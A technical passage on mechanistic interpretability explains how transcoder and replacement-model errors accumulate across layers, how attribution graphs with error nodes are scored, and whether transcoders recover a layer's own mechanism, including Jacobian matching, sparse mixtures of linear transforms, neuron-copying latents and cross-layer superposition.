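The first term is the error already in the stream. The second is the change this error would cause in the output of the original block. The third is the new error from the transcoder. Assume that a change in a block's input changes what the block adds by at most $K$ times as much, and that the new error has length at most $e$. If $\delta_\ell$ is the length of the difference before block $\ell$, then

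$$\delta_{\ell+1} \le (1+K)\,\delta_\ell + e.$$

The difference starts at zero. After one block it is at most $e$, after two at most $e + (1+K)e$, and so on. Summing the series over $L$ blocks gives

$$\delta \le e\,\frac{(1+K)^L - 1}{K}.$$

For $K = 0.1$ and $L = 20$, the bound is about $57e$. The 20 new errors account for $20e$ of this, and amplification by later blocks accounts for the rest. The bound grows quickly with $K$, reaching about $630e$ at $K = 0.3$.

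Real errors should grow more slowly, because the bound assumes they all point in the same direction and that every block amplifies them as much as it can. If the blocks didn't amplify errors and the 20 new errors were all perpendicular to each other, their sum would have length $\sqrt{20}\,e$, or about $4.5e$. Ameisen and colleagues also note that the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in many models. An error that grows at the same rate stays the same size relative to the stream.

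In the derivation, the error that has to be small is the third term, which compares the transcoder with the original block on $\hat x_\ell$, the shifted input that the replacement model produces. Training instead makes the error small on $x_\ell$, the input in the original network. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of a number, and every input in the training text is positive. A transcoder that copies its input then has zero training error. But if an earlier error shifts an input from 0.05 to −0.1, the layer would output 0.1 and the transcoder would output −0.1. A transcoder's FVU on the original network's activations therefore doesn't give the value of $e$ that the bound needs.

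Researchers can test how much the shift in inputs matters by comparing a transcoder with its original layer twice, once on the original network's activations and once on the inputs the transcoder receives in the replacement model.

Researchers can also train all the transcoders together on the network's predictions, so that training includes shifted inputs. But the transcoders may then rely on those particular shifts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that methods trained end to end were less robust to a mismatch between training and evaluation than their own method, which decomposes the network's weights.

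Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov measured the combined effect of many replacements in *DifFRACT*. The image model FLUX.1 keeps separate streams for text and image in its early blocks, with an MLP layer for each. They replaced both MLP layers in 16 blocks, 32 layers in total, and left the attention layers and all later blocks unchanged. On the original model's activations, the FVU ranged from 0.001 to 0.011 for the text layers and from 0.04 to 0.30 for the image layers.

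The model builds an image in four passes through the network, so errors can grow from one pass to the next as well as from layer to layer. Over 512 prompts, the original and replacement models' final image vectors, before conversion to pixels, had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (an angle of about 39 degrees). The replacement model's images kept the composition, object placement and general style of the originals. They differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

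Errors built up across layers, but the images were still recognizable. The replacement might be good enough for studying how the model arranges a scene, but probably not for studying how it draws fur. The test doesn't measure how much of the loss comes from any one layer, or how much the unreplaced later blocks reduced or amplified it.

### Making the match exact for one prompt

Because a replacement model often predicts something other than the original does, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt they study. They call the result a local replacement model. To build it, they run the original network on the prompt and record what happens inside. They then make three changes:

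- Each transcoder replaces its MLP layer, as before.
- The attention patterns and the numbers by which normalization divides stay at their recorded values.
- At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP layer's output and the transcoder's output. This fixed vector is an error node.

Suppose a layer's output on the prompt is (2, 2.4) and the transcoder's output is (1.8, 2.4). The error node is then (0.2, 0), and adding it to the transcoder's output gives the layer's output, (2, 2.4).

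The local replacement model gives exactly the same predictions as the original on this prompt. The first block receives the same input as in the original, and its error node makes its output the same too. The second block therefore also receives the same input, and so on through the last block.

This argument holds however poor the transcoders are. If the transcoder in the example had output (−5, 7), the error node would be (7, −4.6) and the sum would still be (2, 2.4). Even a transcoder that always outputs zero would give an exact match, because the error node would contain the layer's whole output. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder computes what the layer computes.

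The original model and its replacement differ when researchers alter an early activation, because the original MLP layers respond to the change while the error nodes stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation is close but gets worse farther away. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to such changes, and they found that the discrepancies grew over successive layers.

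Rounding errors can make a replacement model's output differ from the original's even when the two should match exactly in theory. *DifFRACT* reports a test in which a local replacement model took over one of the four passes and the original model ran the others. When it took over the last pass, the final image vector had a cosine similarity of 1.0000 to the original's. When it took over the first, the similarity was 0.985, because the three remaining passes amplified the rounding errors.

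### Attribution graphs and their scores

Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to the kind of single-prompt graph that Dunefsky and colleagues traced, and call the result an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the latents active at each position, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Each edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. With the error nodes included, the contributions to each latent add up exactly, apart from constant terms.

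For example, suppose a later latent has encoder vector (1, 0.5) and reads the output (2, 2.4) directly. The transcoder's part, (1.8, 2.4), contributes 1.8 + 1.2 = 3, and the error node, (0.2, 0), contributes 0.2. With the poor transcoder, the transcoder's part would contribute −1.5 and the error node 4.7. These also add up to 3.2, but the large error contribution leaves most of the total unexplained.

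Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what produced the error. A researcher tracing a prediction backward has to stop at these nodes.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is an entry of

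$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens along complete paths. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

Suppose a chain runs from an input token through two latents to the output, and each latent and the output get 80 percent of their input from the previous node and 20 percent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because the path has three links. With six links, the completeness score would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would fall to 0.26. The gap can be as large in real graphs. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score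 of 0.37 with a separate transcoder at each layer.

The replacement score is the stricter test, and the better one for tracing a computation all the way back to the prompt. But both scores count everything that passes through latents as explained, even if no one understands those latents. They also depend on absolute values, so two large errors that cancel each other lower the scores as much as two that reinforce each other.

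Full graphs are too large to read, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20 percent. The pruned graph that readers see therefore scores lower than the full graph if removed nodes count as errors.

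### What the missing part contains

Error nodes would matter less if they contained only random noise, because noise from different layers would tend to cancel. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE errors are far from random. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector, and more than 90 percent of its length. The first result is stronger evidence against randomness, because noise that grew with the activation would also have a predictable length, but not a predictable direction.

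Larger SAEs mostly had difficulty with the same passages as smaller ones, so adding latents may not be enough to remove the error. Engels and colleagues suggest that the half of the error they could not predict linearly may be different in kind from the other half. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more careful procedure reduced this half very little. Adding linear transformations of the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more, so those SAEs apparently capture some of what an SAE at a later layer misses. These results are for SAEs, and a transcoder's errors may have a different structure because it also has to compute the layer's output.

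Errors can also matter for a particular behavior. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced error nodes into graphs of this kind, using SAEs instead of transcoders. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, and wrote each activation as a sum of latents plus an error. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". They estimated how much each latent and each error node affected the choice, kept the most important ones, and set everything else to its average value.

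Removing the residual stream's error nodes hurt performance much more than removing those of the attention and MLP layers. This is probably because the residual stream contains everything written to it so far, so an SAE's error there can include information from any earlier layer. An error at an MLP output includes only part of what that layer adds. This is somewhat reassuring for transcoders, whose errors are also at MLP outputs, but the result is for SAEs on particular tasks.

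Transcoder errors carried a large share of the influence in the image model. In the pruned graphs of *DifFRACT*, latents accounted for 84 percent of the input to the text latents under study, but only 46 percent of the input to the image latents. Error nodes accounted for another 30 percent in the image graphs, though this overstates the transcoders' own errors because it includes input from latents left untraced when the search reached its limit. The difference between text and image still fits the FVU values, which were much higher for the image layers.

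An average share can hide prompts on which a graph explains almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals, for a program that steals passwords, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. On the scrambled words, nearly all the nodes in the graph are error nodes, probably because such text is rare in the data used to train the replacement. The graph includes latents related to refusal at the start of the answer, but a researcher can't trace them back to the words that activated them.

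## Whether a close match recovers the layer's own computation

A transcoder with almost no error might still compute a layer's outputs differently from the layer itself. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list through different steps. A transcoder has less freedom than a sorting program because it has to reproduce the layer's output after a single nonlinearity, but it can still use a different mechanism.

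### Similar outputs from different neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how strongly a layer's outputs determine its neurons. They trained MLPs to imitate the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons, using the same type of MLP as the original. They counted an original neuron as recovered if the imitation had a neuron that read and wrote in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.7. Each direction is a vector with 2,560 entries, and two random vectors of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match this close is very unlikely to arise by chance.

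An imitation with 10,240 neurons had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.023 but recovered only 73 percent of the original neurons. An imitation with 1,280 neurons was large enough to copy about 12 percent of them but recovered less than 1 percent, even though its FVU was only 0.152.

For example, one neuron in the original layer is active on opening parentheses in asides, and no neuron in a narrower imitation has similar weights. Instead, several neurons for other punctuation, especially one for em dashes, push the output partly in the right direction at the right times, and their sum resembles the missing neuron's effect.

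Korznikov and colleagues found the same kind of mixing when they trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer with 8,192. The normalized error was 0.078, but each dense neuron mixed roughly 150 of the sparse layer's neurons.

Researchers add a sparsity penalty to transcoders partly to prevent such mixing, but the penalty can also favor a mechanism that the original layer doesn't use.

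### A transcoder that memorizes an input

Olah's toy model is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the layer's own neurons. Olah then replaced 5 percent of the inputs with copies of a single vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. The transcoder now also learned a latent for that vector, which adds

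$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Its latents for the first three coordinates shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the new latent's activation on the repeated input is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so it writes (1, 1, 1) to the first three coordinates, which is correct. It uses one active latent, while the original mechanism needs three. If the first coordinate falls to 0.5, the layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the latent's activation falls to 0.5, so it writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

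The original layer treats the coordinates separately and has no special response to $p$. The transcoder memorized this input because doing so lowered the sparsity penalty. Olah found that the strength of the effect depended on how often the input was repeated multiplied by how heavily training penalized active latents.

Language models memorize some text, so a transcoder latent for a single passage may accurately reflect the original layer. But a researcher looking only at the transcoder can't tell whether the layer memorized that passage.

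### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The two mechanisms give the same output on $p$ but respond differently to small changes. A Jacobian records these responses. It is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three coordinates, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

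In the transcoder, every output depends on every input. Researchers compare two Jacobians by treating each as a list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity between the lists. The similarity here is $3/(\sqrt3 \times 3)$, or about 0.58, even though the transcoder's outputs match the layer's exactly.

The Jacobian is natural to compare because it is closely related to the weights. In a ReLU layer, it equals the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the Jacobian.

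Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would be very expensive, but a random vector $v$ gives a cheap estimate. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\|^2 = \|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

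In the example, the two matrices differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1, the estimate is 12 when all three entries have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so it averages 6.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing latent, though the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated. Olah presents this remedy as preliminary and notes, among other difficulties, that a transcoder could get around the penalty by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases. Such latents have steep slopes but small activations, so they improve the Jacobian match while adding little to the sparsity penalty.

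A perfect match may also be undesirable if the layer is in superposition. Suppose one feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When only that feature is present, the Jacobian should contain one strong component for it and nine weak ones that result from sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce the weak components too.

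### Addition as a lookup table

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report a related problem in transcoders for real language models, which they say "shatter" computation into very small pieces. For addition, they found latents for single cases such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". A complete table of such cases needs an entry for each of the 100 pairs of final digits.

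A network could handle all 100 pairs with one rule, adding angles, if it placed the digits around a circle with digit $n$ at $36n$ degrees. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 at 324 degrees. These add to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers do arrange numbers geometrically so that simple transformations can do arithmetic.

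The table and the circle give the same answer for every pair, so output error can't distinguish them. Olah treats simplicity, or whether a transcoder describes the mechanism concisely, as a separate concern from faithfulness. Lindsey and colleagues consider the table accurate in some sense but think it misses important structure. They also expect that describing everything a large model does this way would take an impractical number of latents.

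### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing the MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. Its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly, much like a transcoder latent's activation. Unlike a latent, which always writes in the same direction, an active transform multiplies the whole input by a matrix. In the circle example, a transform that is active when the second digit is 9 could rotate the position of the first digit by 324 degrees. Ten such transforms, one for each value of the second digit, could replace the table of 100 cases.

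A full matrix for every transform would need too many parameters, so each transform is the product of two narrow matrices, $U_t$ and $V_t$. Their shared dimension is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the transform can use. For every transform of rank 512, the best mixtures had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each rank had the same total number of parameters. Oldfield and colleagues independently proposed a similar design, the Mixture of Decoders, which uses full-rank transforms that share parameters.

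In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had much lower error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and the same L0. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In a different, 18-layer model, MOLTs also had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders. Larger transcoders seemed to have lower alignment than smaller ones in that test, so adding latents may make a transcoder less faithful.

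A MOLT and a transcoder with the same L0 can differ in complexity, because a transform of rank 512 counts as one active unit but has about as many parameters as 512 latents. Some of the MOLT's gain in Jacobian alignment also follows directly from its design, which avoids the transcoder's limit of one independent direction per active latent.

Interpreting MOLTs is also harder. Researchers can usually describe when a transform is active, for example on periods or Spanish text, but they have more trouble describing what its matrix does. They need SAEs before and after the layer to see which latents the transform connects. Some of the connections Lindsey and colleagues found were informative, but others seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform connecting a "France" latent to a "Paris" latent.

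### Latents that copy single neurons

A transcoder's latents can also be compared with the layer's neurons, which are the units the layer itself uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for latents that copy a single neuron.

These models have gated MLP layers, which complicates the comparison. The two numbers that a gated neuron multiplies are $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ (after a nonlinearity that hardly changes large positive values) and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. When $g$ is large, the gradient of the neuron's activation is approximately

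$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

If $g$ and $u$ have similar sizes, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a latent a copy if its encoder and decoder both match the same unit with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

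Copies account for a large share of activity in later layers, although the exact share depends on the threshold and the layers chosen:

| Where they measured | Threshold | Copies' share of latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, two-thirds of the way through each model | 0.6 | 38 to 83 percent |
| Average over the second half of each model | 0.7 | 14 to 59 percent |

In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, copies made up 9 percent of the latents but 64 percent of the activations at the first of these measurements, because copies are active much more often than other latents.

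When a latent's encoder closely matched a neuron's, the neuron's activation almost perfectly predicted whether the latent was active. The prediction was much worse for latents with weaker encoder matches, even if their decoders matched well.

When a transcoder feature copies a unit of the layer, the transcoder has recovered a real part of the layer's computation, but researchers could have found that unit without training a transcoder. For example, Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. The neurons' activity repeats at regular intervals as the numbers increase, which a mechanism based on circles would require. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94 percent to 24 percent.

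In a transcoder for the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the output directions used for addition. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 31 percent. Removing only the 63 that closely matched the neurons reduced it to 75 percent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that those 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups reduced accuracy far more than removing either one, so the 24 may compensate when the 63 are removed.

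### What the other latents contribute

Shabalin and Piotrowski used Jacobian alignment to test whether latents that don't copy neurons still reflect the layer's computation. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the original layer. The latents that copy neurons had about the same alignment on their own, while the other latents had only about 0.05.

Because each active latent adds only one direction, no sparse transcoder could reach an alignment of 1. If the layer's Jacobian were equally strong in all 2,560 directions, the maximum alignment with 50 active latents would be $\sqrt{50/2560}$, or 0.14. The real Jacobian is stronger in some directions than in others, so the maximum is higher than 0.14. When limited to the same number as the active latents, the most active neurons in late layers scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came most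 of the way to the maximum.

A low score is evidence that the other latents respond to small changes differently from the layer, but they might still predict the layer's response to larger changes. For example, the function $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ has slopes between −9 and 11, while $x$ always has a slope of 1, yet the two functions never differ by more than 0.1. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger changes. A broader check is to compare how well a replacement does on original and shifted inputs, since Bushnaq and colleagues expect a perfectly faithful one to do about equally well on both.

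Training the same transcoder twice gives a separate test of whether its latents reflect something in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the latents in one that had a close match in the other:

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents that recur | Copies of neurons | Copies that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
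| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of the copies recurred, but in the largest dictionary only about 1% of the other latents did. Making the dictionary roughly 30 times larger only about doubled the number of recurring latents.

Many of the unstable latents had barely been trained. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of the copies ended up nearly perpendicular to their random starting directions, while the other latents kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs can have a similar problem.

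JumpReLU transcoders gave different results. In one with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred when training began from another starting point, but only 13,000 were copies of neurons. At least 54,000 latents were stable without being copies, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain why. Most active latents in a JumpReLU transcoder also moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they were copies. The finding that stable latents are mostly copies may therefore be specific to TopK training.

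Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried initializing the encoders to neuron directions plus a little noise. Training reached the same loss faster, and the share of latents whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. Two very different dictionaries can therefore fit the layer equally well, which means the loss alone doesn't identify the units the layer uses.

### Word pairs and the color red

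Transcoders find some interpretable units that no single neuron provides. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they chose the latent in the first six layers that best distinguished text containing the pair from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the text that most activated this latent contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 76 percent of the pairs, compared with almost none when they used neurons instead of latents.

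Groups of eight neurons detected the pairs nearly as accurately as groups of eight latents, so the information was still present in the neurons, although no single neuron was specific to a pair. The transcoders' results also depended on how they were trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the top example contained the pair 22 percent of the time with a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes, but only 3 percent with an ordinary TopK transcoder.

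In a second example, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" to translate. Three neurons in layer 22 were active on it, but none was specific to the color. One also responded to words such as "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had latents for which the most strongly activating examples were all the word "red".

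Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated one of these latents as a combination of four neurons, weighted 0.68, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the latent's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the strongest neuron alone. The latent apparently separates the "red" cases from the other inputs that activate the neuron. But a different transcoder for the same layer used only copies of the three neurons on this prompt.

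To test whether latents can generally subdivide neurons in this way, they trained a transcoder with 16 latents per neuron, where a latent can be active only when its neuron is among the strongest. Its FVU was only 0.026 higher than that of an ordinary transcoder. They remain unsure whether the original network uses concepts such as "red" or the word pairs as units, or whether the transcoder creates them.

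Their main results cover dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their MLP neurons on each token and can have far more neurons in total. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts, individual neurons passed the word-pair test for 20 percent of the pairs, so transcoders may offer less of an advantage there. The main results also cover only transcoders that replace one layer at a time, although a preliminary test raised similar doubts about cross-layer transcoders.

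### Neurons as the replacement

If so much of what transcoders find is already in the neurons, researchers might use the neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues had tried setting every neuron whose activation was below a threshold to zero, but this did worse than transcoders on both FVU and KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same when they kept only the most active neurons at each token. In Gemma 3 4B, their replacement had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the layer's average output.

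They then multiplied the pruned output by a trained matrix and added a constant vector. With this adjustment, pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher FVU across the models tested. Further corrections, such as a linear path from the layer's input, reduced FVU but not KL divergence. So, as with SAEs, some of the variance that transcoders reproduce seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

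A simple correction can help because many weak activations may have a predictable sum. If 1,000 neurons each add about 0.01 in the same direction on every token, setting them to zero removes a steady contribution of about 10, which a constant can restore. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their correction partly to lower KL divergence, while transcoders usually learn only to match layer outputs. The comparison may therefore reflect the training target as well as the quality of the neurons.

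Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that small sets of neurons can control particular behaviors. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the verb-agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used to test SAEs. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when they fixed all but about 200 of its roughly 459,000 neurons at their average values, and lost nearly all of it when they fixed only those 200.

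Two choices made the neuron circuits this small. One was to use the activations before the MLP layer's second weight matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output as "neurons", but those coordinates have no special role, because the second weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together.

Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. They multiplied the change in the neuron's activation by a single gradient, computed while holding attention patterns and other nonlinear factors fixed, whereas the usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. With both changes, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE latents.

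They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 influential neurons, they selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron's activation switched most answers from the capital to the state.

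These results are compatible with those of Ameisen and colleagues, because the two groups ran different tests. Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons by the size of their activations, set the rest to zero and compared predictions on varied text. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on one behavior and fixed the rest at their averages. A few hundred neurons can control the choice between two verb forms even if predicting ordinary text requires many more. Arora and colleagues also point out that Ameisen and colleagues didn't report testing their tracing method on the full set of neurons.

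Using neurons avoids the question of whether a learned dictionary matches the layer's own units, but Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 gave attribution graphs with higher replacement scores than pruned neurons did, but their own TopK transcoders did not.

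## How a feature can be spread across layers and missed by layer-by-layer matching

A per-layer transcoder may miss a feature in cross-layer superposition, because neurons in several layers compute it in parallel. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, believed that many features in large models are spread across layers this way. Training adjusts weights only to lower the loss, which may be about the same whether one layer computes a feature or several compute it together.

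### Layers as parallel branches

Take two consecutive MLP layers, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and ignore attention and normalization. If the residual stream starts as $x$, it ends as

$$x + M_1(x) + M_2\big(x + M_1(x)\big).$$

The second layer reads the first layer's output along with $x$. But if $M_1$ writes only in directions that $M_2$ doesn't read, then $M_2(x + M_1(x))$ equals $M_2(x)$, and the result is $x + M_1(x) + M_2(x)$. The two layers then act as one wider layer with both sets of neurons, and their order makes no difference. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes successive layers as "almost parallel branches", with an extra connection that lets the earlier one influence the later one.

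In *FFN Fusion*, Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025) studied how much that extra connection matters in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, with the aim of making the model faster. For each pair of blocks, they removed one and measured how much the direction of the other's output changed. All later blocks depended heavily on blocks 0 and 5, but a long run of blocks in the second half of the model depended little on each other.

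They then merged 49 consecutive MLP layers from this run into four wide layers, each combining between 8 and 15 of the originals. The layers in a group then received the same input, so none could use another's output. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 84.2 to 82.8 percent before any retraining. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.8 to 8.4 out of 10. Bercovich and colleagues say that deleting the 49 layers would have damaged the model severely. The layers were therefore necessary, but mostly did not depend on the outputs of the other layers in their group.

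An earlier step had removed the attention layers from these blocks. In an ordinary transformer, an early MLP layer can also influence a later one through attention, so the layers may be less independent. The experiment shows that a network could divide one feature among these layers with little loss of performance. It doesn't show that any feature is in cross-layer superposition, because independent layers might each compute different features.

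Lindsey and colleagues think it might be natural for features to be spread across layers when a network has more layers than a computation has steps. In a model with 100 layers, a feature that takes one step to compute could be computed in many different layers.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes superposition in storing features from superposition in computing them. Cross-layer superposition is the second kind, so it can occur even though all layers write to the same residual stream. A feature can be an ordinary direction in that stream while the neurons that produce it belong to different layers. The paper also mentions preliminary findings that attention heads, which run in parallel within a layer, share circuits in a similar way.

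### Four ways a feature can involve two layers

A feature can appear in several layers for other reasons. In the table, F is the feature, G is an intermediate result, and an arrow points from what a layer reads to what it writes.

| Case | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Strength of F after each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | input → half of F | input → other half of F | 0.5, then 1 |
| Persistence | input → F | leaves F alone | 1, then 1 |
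| Amplification | input → weak F | weak F → more F | 0.5, then 1 |
| Multi-step circuit | input → G | G → F | 0, then 1 |

Of the four cases, only joint computation is cross-layer superposition. Per-layer transcoders can describe the other three. Under persistence, the first layer's transcoder needs a latent for F, and the second layer's doesn't. Under amplification, the second layer's transcoder needs a latent that both reads and writes F. In a multi-step circuit, one latent writes G, and another reads G and writes F.

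When researchers train a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer, each SAE has to learn the features that persist from earlier layers again. Lindsey and colleagues give an example with five successive layers. Two features are present throughout, and MLP layers combine them into a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents for these three features, five for each of the first two and three for the third.

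Joint computation and amplification are the hardest to tell apart because both give strengths of 0.5 and then 1 in the table. Lindsey and colleagues note that a feature that forms gradually could be either. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that removes the first layer's contribution before the second layer runs. *fmxcoders*, which studies dictionaries shared between layers, lists both persistence and joint construction by parallel MLP layers among the ways features span layers in trained transformers.

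### Computing many features with shared neurons

The clearest example of joint computation builds on a one-layer network. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider $m$ yes-or-no features, only a few of which are true at a time. For every pair, the layer has to compute a new feature that is true when both are true, a task they call the universal AND.

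The direct solution uses one neuron per pair. If $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is 1 only when both are 1. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead let each neuron read a random subset $S$ of the features and compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \in S} b_k - 1\Big),$$

where $b_k$ is the value of feature $k$. The neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are true. It can't tell which two, but an average over many neurons can. To find out whether features A and B are both true, take the average over all the neurons that read both.

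Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 10 percent. About 100 neurons then read both A and B, and about 10 of those also read any given third feature C. The average over the 100 neurons depends on which features are true:

| True features | Response of the 100 neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | all have value 1 | 1 |
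| A and C | about 10 have value 1 | 0.1 |
| C and D | about 1 has value 1 | 0.01 |
| A, B and C | about 90 have value 1 and 10 have value 2 | 1.1 |
| A and four others, but not B | about 34 are active | 0.4 |

A threshold of 0.7 separates the cases where both A and B are true from the rest. The same 10,000 neurons do this for all 499,500 pairs. The errors grow with the number of features that are true at once (see the last row), so the method relies on sparsity.

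If each input has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of $\log m$ for a fixed error and a fixed number of true features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, as researchers expect in a residual stream, the proof requires about $\sqrt m$ neurons. The paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$, which is also the width its proof requires for long chains of such layers, where every second layer has to correct errors that would otherwise grow. For a million features, ignoring constants and logarithms, these widths are 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, compared with 500 billion pairs of features.

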